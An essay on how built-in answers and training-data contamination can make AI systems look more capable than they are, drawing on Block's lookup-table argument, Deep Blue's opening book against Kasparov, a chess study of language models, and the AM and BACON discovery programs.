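# How built-in answers and leaked data make AI systems look more capable than they are

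## What a capability test is meant to show, and how a system can pass without the ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The items may be mathematics problems, bugs to fix in computer programs, or questions about laboratory work, and the score is usually the percentage that the system gets right. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that this score ends up in press releases and regulatory filings. Readers take it as a sign of capability, meaning what a system can do across a stated range of tasks, including tasks it has not seen before.

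A high test score is sometimes a poor sign of ability. A system can score well because its makers wrote the answers into it, or because it picked up information about the test that it will not have in actual use. This problem came up with chess programs and with early programs that people credited with scientific discoveries, and it has come up again with tests of coding, forecasting and biology.

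Most of the systems that researchers now test are language models, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. Developers train a model by running an enormous body of text through it, much of it from the web, and adjusting the numbers so that the token that actually came next (a word or a piece of one) becomes a little more probable. They usually then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. To test the model, an examiner gives it the test items, collects its answers, and marks them against an answer key or, for a programming task, by running the code. The numbers normally stay fixed during the test, so whatever the model uses to answer, beyond the question itself and any tools the examiner supplies, came from training.

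### From a sample of tasks to an ability

A capability test is meant to show how well a system handles a wider class of tasks than the test contains. The examiner already has the answers to the test items, so the system's answers are useful only as evidence about that class. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that a benchmark is there to assess performance on tasks similar but not identical to its items, so a high score means little unless there is reason to think it predicts performance on those other tasks. We therefore infer from a system's success on most of the items that it can solve most tasks like them.

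Under the right conditions, that step is very reliable. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains why with a dartboard that is black except for one red region. Someone throws darts at it at random, and three quarters of them hit red. That could easily be luck with four darts, but with a hundred it is hard to believe that red covers less than half the board.

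Shieber then calculates how likely a system without the ability is to pass. Suppose a system has the ability if it can handle at least half of all possible tasks, and the examiner passes it only if it gets more than three quarters of the sample right. For a sample of k items, the chance that a system without the ability passes is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred items and about 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

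These odds hold only if the darts land at random. Someone who knew beforehand where they would land could paint a thousand small red spots on a black board. Every dart would hit red, and the thrower would wrongly conclude that the whole board was red. The inference therefore requires that nobody, on purpose or by accident, gave the sample special treatment before the test. Shieber's example of breaking this condition is the "cooked demo", in which the examiner keeps to a line of conversation that she knows the programmers have prepared. To an outsider, the transcript looks the same as an honest one. Shieber concludes that the only way to be sure a demonstration is not cooked is to ask the questions oneself.

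Real benchmarks are not random samples, even when everyone is honest. As Esposito and Zhang point out, designers choose items that cover a range of difficulty and have clear, checkable answers, so the score is evidence only about questions of that kind. This is a milder fault than special treatment, which can leave a score that is not evidence about anything outside the sample.

### Built-in answers and leakage

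A built-in, or hard-coded, answer is one that the makers wrote into the system, either in full or by doing most of the work towards it. For example, a child's quiz toy lights up "Paris" when the child presses "France" because its designer wired in the capitals. The toy can't answer for a country that is not on the board. Makers seldom store the bare answer, but they may arrange a problem so that the system has only one short step left to take.

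Leakage is information about the right answer that reaches a system in testing but would not be available to it in use. For example, a pupil might see the exam paper the night before. Leakage can also happen during the test. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. (One of Block's colleagues told him that the story is true.) Jones could not play this well against a single opponent, because he would have no moves to copy.

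The usual form of leakage in language models is contamination, where the training data contains test items or equivalents of them. This can happen without anyone cheating, because benchmark authors publish their items, other people copy and discuss them online, and developers collect web text in bulk. The model doesn't have to memorise anything word for word. Fodor notes that exposure to sample problems from a benchmark can teach a model the statistical regularities of that benchmark, which raises its score without improving its general reasoning. He compares this with IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores on the part they practised and makes the test a worse predictor of how they do at other things.

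It is fair to let a system look things up during a test, as in an open-book exam, if it will have the same information when people use it. A system that can always consult an encyclopedia may consult one in the test, because the examiner wants to measure the system that people will actually use. Giving it the answer key is unfair, because nobody has a key to the questions that users will bring.

A contaminated model keeps its memorised answers after the test, just as the quiz toy keeps its wiring, but those answers do not cover the new questions it meets in use. The comparison therefore has to be between the help available for a test item and the help available for a typical task in use. The same store of answers can be fair for one job and misleading for another. If passengers only ask a railway enquiry machine about trains in its timetable, then looking them up is the whole job, and a test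 made of timetable questions measures the machine fairly. The same score would be no evidence that the machine could draw up a timetable.

### Block's stored-table machine

Block uses Jones to defend a more extreme example, a machine that has a built-in answer for everything. He is arguing against a view of intelligence that people had drawn from the Turing Test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this view, being intelligent (having thought or reason at all) is simply having the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

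The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so many letters in that time. Suppose a large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine replies only by searching these recordings. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

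The argument then runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, for any test up to the length its programmers prepared for.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It matches strings and copies out the next one, and Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

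Block distinguishes machines that have general methods from machines that only look up stored answers. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that premise 3 would deny intelligence to every computer, since people program them all. It is the most useful part of the paper for anyone judging a test score. If engineers give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, what it does with them is its own, much as a child's cleverness does not belong to its parents. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact point in that exact conversation.

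McDermott (2013) disputes premise 3. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, he argues that such a table could in principle be an automatically "optimized" version of a program that models a human mind, and that anyone who attributes mental states to the original program should attribute them to the table too.

The more common reply is that the table could never exist. Block considers this himself, using a figure he admits is arbitrary. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, there are 10³⁰ possible conversations of two sentences and 10^(15n) of n sentences. An hour's test might run to 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing the conversations as a branching tree takes much less space, because the programmers then need only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But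 if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

Shieber asks how long such a machine could keep up a conversation if it were as big as the universe. He assumes one bit of storage in each of the smallest regions that physics allows and rounds the total up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Using Block's figures, the list of conversations exceeds that capacity at the fourteenth sentence. Shieber's own calculation uses the information content of English, about one bit per character, and gives a limit of some 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk. Errors in the physics hardly matter, since a capacity of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would raise the limit only to about 800 words. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also allows for the time signals need to cross so large a store, which lowers the limit to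 about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

Block is attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it, even if nobody could build the machine. Shieber accepts this, but replies that an examiner is looking for evidence rather than logical certainty. For any machine that fits inside the universe, he argues, passing a series of unrestricted tests is overwhelming evidence that it is not reading from a table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the argument that a compact program could pass only if it had representations of concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how so small a program does so much. He declines to say whether that would make it a mind.

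The giant table is impossible to build only because the judge may say anything. If the programmers know a benchmark's questions in advance, they need just one answer per question, so the storage grows only in proportion to the length of the test. A thousand answers of two thousand characters each come to two million characters, which fits on any phone. McDermott adds that even the giant table needs a time limit fixed in advance and judges who cannot compare their conversations, since they might otherwise notice that all the replies come from one script. A published benchmark is much easier to pass with stored answers because its length and questions are both fixed.

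A present-day language model is much too small to hold a reply to everything anyone might ask, but easily large enough to hold the answers to many published tests. Examiners therefore rely heavily on held-out items, which are test items they have kept out of training so that a model cannot succeed by having seen them. They hope to find generalization, which is success on tasks that differ from those the system was built or trained on.

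### Inflated, incapable, harmless

When people discover leakage, they tend to treat three conclusions as interchangeable, although each needs separate evidence: that the score is inflated, that the system lacks the ability, and that the system is harmless.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard items, 40 of which were in a model's training data. The model recalls all 40 answers and works out 30 of the other 60, so it scores 70. On new items it would get only about half right. Esposito and Zhang write a score as the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic gap and random noise, and they include contamination in the gap. Here the quality is 50, and contamination adds a gap of 20 points. A gap does not show that the quality is zero. Showing that would require testing the model on new items and finding that it fails nearly all of them. Contamination alone does not prove that there is a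 gap either, because the model may have been able to solve the leaked items anyway.

A system that lacks an ability can still cause harm, because harm depends on what people can do with an output and hardly at all on how the system produced it. A burglar can learn to pick locks from a printed manual, even though the manual has no abilities. Similarly, a correct procedure for something dangerous works just as well if a model memorised it as if the model reasoned it out. How much damage it could do depends on the procedure and on whether the same person could have found it as easily in a library.

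## Deep Blue and its prepared chess openings

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. It was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a match under tournament rules. Some of its moves were built-in answers, because grandmasters had prepared its openings. In the last game, one prepared move nearly decided the match within minutes. Its designers later published a detailed account of the machine, so we can tell fairly well which moves it looked up and which it computed.

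### How Deep Blue chose a move

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by three of the machine's builders, describes 30 general-purpose processors controlling 480 special chess chips. Together the chips examined about 100 million positions a second in sharp positions and close to 200 million in quiet ones. They averaged 126 million over the longer searches of the 1997 match.

Deep Blue scored each position with an evaluation function, a formula for which side stands better and by how much. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, some as simple as a certain piece on a certain square. Each pattern had a value, and the score was essentially the sum of those values. For rooks, the chip checked each file (a column of the board) for such things as whether pawns blocked it, how many rooks could use it and how close it was to the centre. This gave 192 combinations for each side,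 each of which needed a value. The team set most of the values by hand, with help from Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster IBM had hired to work on the machine full-time.

Deep Blue searched by trying each possible move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick the move best for itself. In three minutes it could look about twelve moves ahead along every line, counting White's and Black's moves separately. It looked much further along forcing lines, where checks and threats leave few sensible replies. Its designers estimated that in some positions it followed these lines for about forty moves.

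Deep Blue also had three stores of ready-made chess knowledge. The opening book held about 4,000 positions with a recommended move for each. Benjamin and three other grandmasters, Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas, compiled it by hand, favouring openings that led to positions the machine played well. The "extended book" was far larger and was built automatically from about 700,000 grandmaster games. A formula rated the moves that people had played in each of several million opening positions. A move earned more points if many strong players had chosen it, recently and with success, or if a commentator had marked it as good. The endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces left, counting kings and pawns, and recorded which were lost.

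When it was Deep Blue's turn to move, it went through these steps:

1. It looked for the position in the opening book. If the position was there, it played the stored move at once.
2. If not, it looked in the extended book and gave the moves listed there a bonus or a penalty, worth at most about half a pawn. When one move's bonus was very large and the others were much smaller, it could play that move without any search.
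3. Otherwise it searched. A move with a bonus of a tenth of a pawn came out on top unless another move scored better by more than that.
4. Whenever a line in the search ran down to five pieces, an endgame database supplied the verdict.
5. When its time for the move ran out, usually after about three minutes, it played the move with the best score. It took longer if the score of the leading move had just dropped.

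The opening book and the endgame databases are purely look-up tables. The evaluation function also contains a lot of human chess knowledge, but no stored moves. It can score any of the roughly 10⁴³ legal positions, nearly all of which the team never saw. Unlike Block's stored-table machine, Deep Blue was therefore mostly a general method for playing chess, with stored answers for the opening and the endgame.

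### The knight sacrifice in game 6

Kasparov and Deep Blue each had 2½ points before the last game. Kasparov had the black pieces and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played. The game followed thousands of earlier ones until his seventh move, when he pushed a pawn to h6 (written 7...h6) to attack a white knight.

Grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who was commentating for the audience, explains in *1997 Rematch* that Black normally brings out a bishop before playing the pawn move. In Kasparov's order, White has two serious options. The knight can retreat to e4, which leaves Black comfortable, or capture a pawn on e6 (8.Nxe6), where another pawn can take it. White then has one pawn for the knight. In return, Black's king is stuck in the centre with its own pieces in the way. Strong players already knew that the capture was good for White, but the benefit comes many moves later and is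 hard to measure.

Deep Blue took the pawn immediately, because the move was in its opening book. Kasparov answered with 8...Qe7, a known mistake. In Seirawan's database, White had won every game that continued this way. Kasparov resigned after White's nineteenth move, a little over an hour into the game.

Kasparov later said that he had known about the sacrifice and expected a computer not to play it. In an interview transcribed in Peterson's *What is Garry up to?* (2018), he reasoned that machines do not give up a piece for a pawn unless they can see a concrete result. A machine that had to work the move out for itself would therefore retreat the knight, and he assumed that the grandmasters had not put this position in Deep Blue's opening book. He had some evidence for this, since his team believed that Deep Blue's openings came from ChessGenius, a commercial program, and he told the journalist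 Peter Doggers that he had seen that program move the knight back to e4. "I just believed it would never take on e6," he says in Doggers's *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*.

People who watched the game thought 7...h6 was a slip. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order, and they cite his look of horror when he realised it. His later explanation may make the move sound more deliberate than it was. But if it is true, he may have been right about how a chess computer of 1997 would reply if it had to calculate, and he lost because Deep Blue played a prepared move instead.

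A 2009 magazine interview with Illescas made the move look even more like a planted answer. He said that the team had worked on this very variation on the morning of the game, according to a summary in *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009). Kasparov had never played it before. Kasparov wrote to the magazine that Illescas's comments went a long way to justify his doubts about IBM's conduct. However, Benjamin and Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's main developer, have both said that 8.Nxe6 had been in the book for weeks. When Doggers asked Illescas about this by email, he deferred to Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann."

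The team could have made a change that morning, since it kept a small "override" book for last-minute corrections. But Campbell and colleagues write that none of their preparation specifically for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match, which is consistent with the move having long been in the general book. I give more weight to the account that places the change weeks earlier, because Illescas deferred to it.

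The date when someone entered the move hardly matters for judging the machine, because the move was a stored answer whether it was entered in April or on the morning of the game. The date does matter for judging whether someone at IBM had guessed or learned what Kasparov was going to play.

Kasparov's eleventh move, 11...b5, was new, so from then on Deep Blue had no earlier games to follow. It found its remaining moves by search, including a bishop sacrifice on move 17 that won Kasparov's queen for a rook and a bishop. Seirawan was not convinced that it understood the position the book had given it. He suggested a quiet pawn move, 11...a5, instead. The machine might well have tried to win the queen as before, but Black would have come out of the exchange in good shape.

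### How much of the result the openings explain

Without game 6, the score is 2½ each. The stored sacrifice can therefore explain why Deep Blue won the match, but not how it tied the world's highest-rated player over the other five games. Stored openings might have helped in those games too, and there is some evidence of how much.

In game 2 of the earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won 4–2, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book. The extended book still kept it in line with established opening play up to move 13, and it reached a respectable position before Kasparov beat it. Deep Blue could therefore get through an opening without the 4,000 hand-made positions. The game does not show how it would have played with no stored openings at all, because the extended book is a digest of human games.

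In Game 2 of the 1997 match, Deep Blue's first nine moves came from the opening book. The next eight came from the extended book without a search, and two more had small bonuses. Kasparov then played a new move, and Deep Blue won the game over the remaining 26 moves without help from stored openings. Schaeffer and Plaat thought few people would have guessed that White was the computer.

Human work went into those 26 moves as well. Benjamin traced one of them, the pawn advance 26.f4, to his laboratory sessions, where he had forced the machine to play blocked positions until it learned to open them with such pawn moves. He adds that the team may have set the value of these moves unusually high to make sure the machine played them. Campbell and colleagues say that a related rule was critical in this game. It gives a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in front of it can capture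 an enemy pawn. Someone had to devise that rule, but could do so without foreseeing the position in which it would matter.

Kasparov found it hard to believe that a computer had played this game. He was most disturbed by 37.Be4, a restrained bishop move that passed up the chance to win pawns, and he hinted that a person had stepped in. Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. The machine spent about 15 minutes on that move, roughly five times its usual allowance, because its first choice won material but deeper search showed how much counterplay Black would get. Eight moves later it allowed Kasparov a draw that lay slightly beyond the depth it could search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned. Finding the difficult move and then missing the draw would be odd for a human, but it is what one would expect from a machine that calculates very well up to a certain depth and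 not at all past it.

Campbell and colleagues report that the endgame databases, the part of Deep Blue that most purely looked up stored answers, played no critical role against Kasparov. In 1997 only game 4 came near an ending that needed them, and patterns in the chess chips already covered that ending.

One piece of evidence on the other side is that Deep Blue did better when Kasparov played normal openings, as we would expect if stored openings had inflated its results. Kasparov spent much of the match trying to get the machine out of its book with openings that hardly anyone plays, which roughly amounted to testing it on held-out items. In game 3 he began by pushing a pawn one square (1.d3), as the move lists in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* show. He pointed out to Doggers that he lost only the two games in which he played a normal opening. Deep Blue scored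 two out of two in those games and one and a half out of four in the others.

But six games are very few, and Kasparov had the advantage of the white pieces in three of the four games with unusual openings. Those openings also hurt him by leading to positions that did not suit him. Scoring one and a half points out of four against Kasparov, with most of the book out of play, is still very strong chess. A smaller version of the machine, with 24 chips instead of 480, had beaten two other grandmasters in short matches that spring.

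### Grandmasters memorise openings too

Human masters prepare in much the same way. In game 2 of 1997, Kasparov also followed known opening play until his new move on turn 19. Seirawan calls Kasparov arguably the finest opening theoretician in the world, and describes the line in game 6 as a well-known trap that Caro-Kann players learn to avoid. If a human grandmaster had won that game with the same memorised sacrifice, people would have said that Kasparov forgot his theory, and nobody would have concluded that his opponent couldn't play chess.

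The opening book doesn't count as leakage, since Deep Blue would have it in every game it played. Kasparov could fairly complain about unequal preparation. IBM had his games, and it added features to Deep Blue's evaluation function to address problems that had shown up in their 1996 games. He had asked to see Deep Blue's games before the rematch, but his contract turned out to cover only those from official competitions, and there were none. Kasparov has always maintained that he was the stronger player, and the unequal preparation is a reason to doubt that the better player won, but it is no reason to think that the machine was weak.

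### From chess to general intelligence

The press concluded much more from the match than that IBM had built a strong chess player. *Newsweek*'s cover story was titled "The Brain's Last Stand". According to Schaeffer and Plaat, many articles treated the match as a test of whether humans were still the most intelligent, and warned that a defeat would damage our picture of ourselves as the work of Galileo and Darwin had. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" in game 2, and that the moment might be worth a Nobel Prize. Nearly thirty years later, Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026) still credits the match with changing how the world saw artificial intelligence.

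Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer scientists, objected at the time. They agreed that beating the champion was a milestone, but thought it small beside the practical problems that researchers in artificial intelligence were trying to solve. They compared the press to an audience that a conjuror has fooled. Talk-show hosts made a similar point with jokes about what Deep Blue still couldn't do, such as jump over a fence or go on a date. Other researchers were arguing over the same question that year, at a workshop on what the match meant for the field. One of the papers there, by Richard Korf, had the title *Does Deep Blue use AI?*

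Great chess is quite a good sign of general intelligence in a person, so it is natural to infer the same about a machine. Someone who plays like Kasparov has learned the game using memory, planning and concentration that are useful for other things too. Deep Blue reached the same standard by a different method. According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, it examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two. There was therefore no reason to expect Deep Blue to have the other abilities that usually accompany great chess in a person.

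Deep Blue could not have played draughts, because its hardware was built for chess. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight grid of circuits representing the chessboard. The patterns in the evaluation function were features of chess positions, and the team could not add a new one without making a new chip. The AI researcher François Chollet later used cases like this to make a general criticism of games as tests of intelligence.

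Deep Blue was mostly as good at chess as it looked. The exception was one game, in which a spectator who thought the machine had calculated 8.Nxe6 would have overrated its judgement. Deep Blue did look more intelligent in general than it was, but the opening book had little to do with that, because without the book it would have played chess somewhat worse and still could not have done anything else.

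### Language models in unfamiliar positions

Researchers can tell where Deep Blue's opening book ended and its search began, but they cannot make that separation for a language model. The model was trained on a great deal of chess material, and whatever it retained is spread through the same parameters it uses for everything else. Researchers have to change the positions to find out how much of its play depends on familiar ones.

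*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses three sets of 500 positions. The familiar set contains openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the near set, a program made ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game and threw out any position that was in the database. These positions are new but still look like chess. For the random set, the program randomly placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board.

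Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess program far stronger than any human then measured how much the move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as the best move, and one that loses well above 100 is a blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss, with the share of illegal moves in brackets.

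| Model | Familiar | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |

The first three rows show models at their lowest reasoning setting, where they answer with little or no working. All of them play the familiar openings decently but the random boards very badly. (Each model gave its move in two notations, and the GPT-5 rows use the second, which changes the figures slightly.) For comparison, the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself without any human games, had average losses between 4 and 54 on the three sets and made no illegal moves.

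Weaker moves on strange boards could mean that strange boards are harder. Pleiss and colleagues accept this possibility, and they had no human players to compare with, so they rely more on the illegal moves as evidence. The rules are the same in every position, and someone who knows them should play more slowly on an odd board but still follow them.

That is a good argument, but it is weakened by how often the player to move is in check in the random set: 54% of positions, against 0.4% in the familiar set. A player in check may only make moves that end the check. Depending on the model, these positions produced between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on the random boards. Without them, the effect is smaller but still present. For GPT-4o, an older model, the share of illegal moves in positions without check still rose from 32.7% in the near set to 51.7% in the random one. Claude's figure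 also includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, and excluding those lowers its rate on random boards from 72% to 54%.

The researchers could not inspect any model's training data either, so they had to guess which positions were familiar from how often each one occurs in the database. The guess is reasonable for standard openings, which chess books and websites often repeat.

The last row fits least well with the idea that these models mostly recall. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the relative gain per thousand reasoning tokens shrank as the positions became less familiar. But GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on the random boards as on the familiar ones, and harder problems may just need more work for the same progress. On the near boards, none of which appears in the database, moderate reasoning cut the average loss by 85%, a larger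 relative gain than on the familiar openings, and GPT-5 made no illegal moves.

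## AM and BACON, two programs said to make discoveries

AM and BACON, two programs of the 1970s, rediscovered parts of mathematics and physics. It is much harder to tell how much of their success their makers had built in than it is with Deep Blue. The makers did not write the results directly into either program, but critics of both thought the makers had done most of the work of discovery beforehand.

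AM and BACON are examples of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols, such as words, formulas and lists, by rules that people write. Unlike a language model, which learns from a mass of examples, such a program starts with only what its makers put in. AM's author, Douglas Lenat, explained the idea behind such programs in his *Computers and Thought Lecture*: hard thinking is a search through an immense number of possibilities, and people manage it because they have rules of thumb about where to look.

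### From sets to prime numbers

AM was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford. Lenat (1976) reports that the program began with elementary ideas about sets and went on to define natural numbers, multiplication, divisors and primes. It also proposed the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that each number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM proposed statements that had held in the examples it tried, but it could not prove them.

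AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, lists, equality, the union of two sets, and composition (doing one operation and then another). Lenat did not include a concept of number. Each concept was a form with about 25 blanks for its definition, examples, generalizations, worth and so on, and most were empty. Lenat also wrote 242 rules of thumb, which he rounded to 250 in his summary, to determine how AM filled in a blank, when it created a new concept, and how it rated a concept's interest.

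AM worked from a list of tasks, each with its reasons and a priority. It carried out the top task, added any new tasks that the rules suggested, and then took whichever task was now at the top. Pieced together from the runs that Lenat prints, its route to the primes was roughly this:

1. AM searched for pairs of structures that were equal and found hardly any. One rule said that a concept with very few examples may be too strict, so AM made looser versions of equality. One of them was "same size", which holds between any two collections with equally many members.
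2. One of the 115 starting concepts was an operation called Canonize. It builds a function that turns each collection into a standard version, so that two collections are the same size exactly when their standard versions are equal. For a collection of three things, the standard version was three identical marks. These bundles of marks became AM's numbers.
3. Pooling two bundles gives addition. AM reached multiplication by several routes, then ran it backwards to get all the ways of splitting a number into factors. Merging those factors into one set gave the number's divisors.
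4. Another rule said to look at cases where an operation gives an extreme result, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found no number with none, and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three.
5. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, and their square roots all had two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised its interest rating for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The person at the keyboard then typed in a name for them, "Primes".

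Some of AM's output reads like a mathematician's judgement. For example, it printed a warning that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless", which Lenat thought quite correct. The warning came from a single rule, which attached a note to the primes when AM created them by looking at extreme cases of divisors. According to the note, conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would probably be useful. Goldbach's conjecture is about addition, so the note did not cover it.

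### How much of the route Lenat had prepared

Lenat expected readers to suspect that he had tuned the program to produce this one chain of results, and he denied it. He thought it unfair to include a rule that could guide AM in only one situation. The rule about extreme results, for instance, also led AM from the intersection of two sets to the idea of sets with no members in common. The most general tenth of the concepts held 73% of the rules. When Lenat added about two dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM used the same general rules to define parallel lines and similar triangles.

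Lenat may have chosen the rules with the answers in mind, even though they were not a disguised list of answers. In his own summary, he explains that one might collect such rules by taking a known discovery, asking which simpler ideas and which general rule would have led to it, and repeating this until only basic notions remain. His example is the prime numbers, and the first rule he extracts from it is the one about extreme results. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls rules of thumb "compiled hindsight". A rule distilled from past discoveries can be perfectly general, but if a program uses it to repeat one of those discoveries, that is weak evidence of what the program would do where nobody knows the answer yet.

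I am more suspicious of Canonize than of any of the rules. It does exactly what AM needed to get from "same size" to number, and it appears once in Lenat's task-by-task list of his best run, at the step that produces numbers. The route was also fragile at this point, since AM never reached numbers when Lenat removed the concept of equality.

Lenat wrote that his rules might "unconsciously encode a path" to anything he already knew, so he counted as ultimate discoveries only results that were new to both him and the user. AM made a couple of these. One concerned numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite of primes. Lenat had thought them a waste of time, but AM's rules kept giving them a high priority, and they turned out to be a fruitful subject, which the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied decades earlier. AM couldn't take the idea far, and Lenat developed it by hand.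 Even so, this is the best evidence that his rules could lead to results he had not planned.

Such successes were rare. AM created about 200 concepts. Lenat thought some 130 of them were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. He counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". For example, AM at one stage kept composing the operation Compose with itself.

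In a paper also called *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) checked the claims for the program against Lenat's own description of how it worked. They found the performance impressive and the techniques "somewhat obscure". They saw this as a common fault in the field, where researchers built impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory inside them and so left others no stable base to build on.

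Lenat writes that all the discoveries in his thesis come from runs without guidance. Yet his list for the best run records that AM had to prompt the user for a good way of computing square roots, and that the user also supplied better methods for finding factors and divisors. AM already had slow methods for these, so the help did not direct its search. But AM gave each task only a few seconds, and without faster methods it would have had fewer examples in which to find patterns. Lenat also says that he touched up the wording of the printed example, replacing a more abstract description with "numbers with 2 divisors", a kind of phrase AM did not have. People also supplied the names, and a reader who sees "unique factorization conjecture" brings to it a lot of mathematics that AM did not have.

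### Why small changes to Lisp code gave good mathematics

AM's performance got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. It could define new concepts but could not write good rules of thumb for them, so it kept applying rules designed for sets and simple operations. In *EURISKO*, Lenat calls this AM's "ultimate failure". He designed his next program, Eurisko, to discover rules of thumb the way AM had discovered concepts.

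This was much harder than he expected, which led him to a new explanation of why AM had worked. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by changing that code slightly. Lenat and Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that this succeeded because Lisp already matched the mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produced the code for another.

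One example is AM's step from equality to "same size". A Lisp program normally tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first members and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. If you delete the comparison of first members, the test only checks whether both lists run out at the same time, and so whether they are the same size. If you instead delete the part that tests the rest of each list, you get a test for lists that begin with the same member, which AM also produced. Similarly, if you make both inputs to the multiplication code the same, you get squaring.

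Rules of thumb are not so closely related to Lisp, and when Lenat made the same kind of small changes to the code for a good rule, the result was usually useless. Trying the method on rules was roughly like testing a system on held-out items. The method did well in elementary mathematics and badly on different material, so much of its success must have come from the match between the language and the subject. A few small edits to AM's starting ideas, as Lenat had written them in Lisp, were enough to produce the concept of number, which he had not written in himself. He apparently did not realise how much the language helped.

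Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM at first seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it did something new and interesting, but a methodological failure because researchers did not follow it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed.

### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

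BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the late 1970s. It looked for laws in tables of measurements. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, describes its rules as ones that detect constancies and trends. The three that matter most here are:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, propose that as a law.
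- If two quantities increase together, consider their ratio.
- If one quantity increases as another decreases, consider their product.

Each ratio or product then becomes a new column in the table, and the program applies the rules again.

Under Johannes Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to orbit. We can see how BACON's rules find this law by using the distances (D) and periods (P) that Wolfram (2019) lists for the four inner planets in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*, with the Earth's distance and the year as units.

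| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

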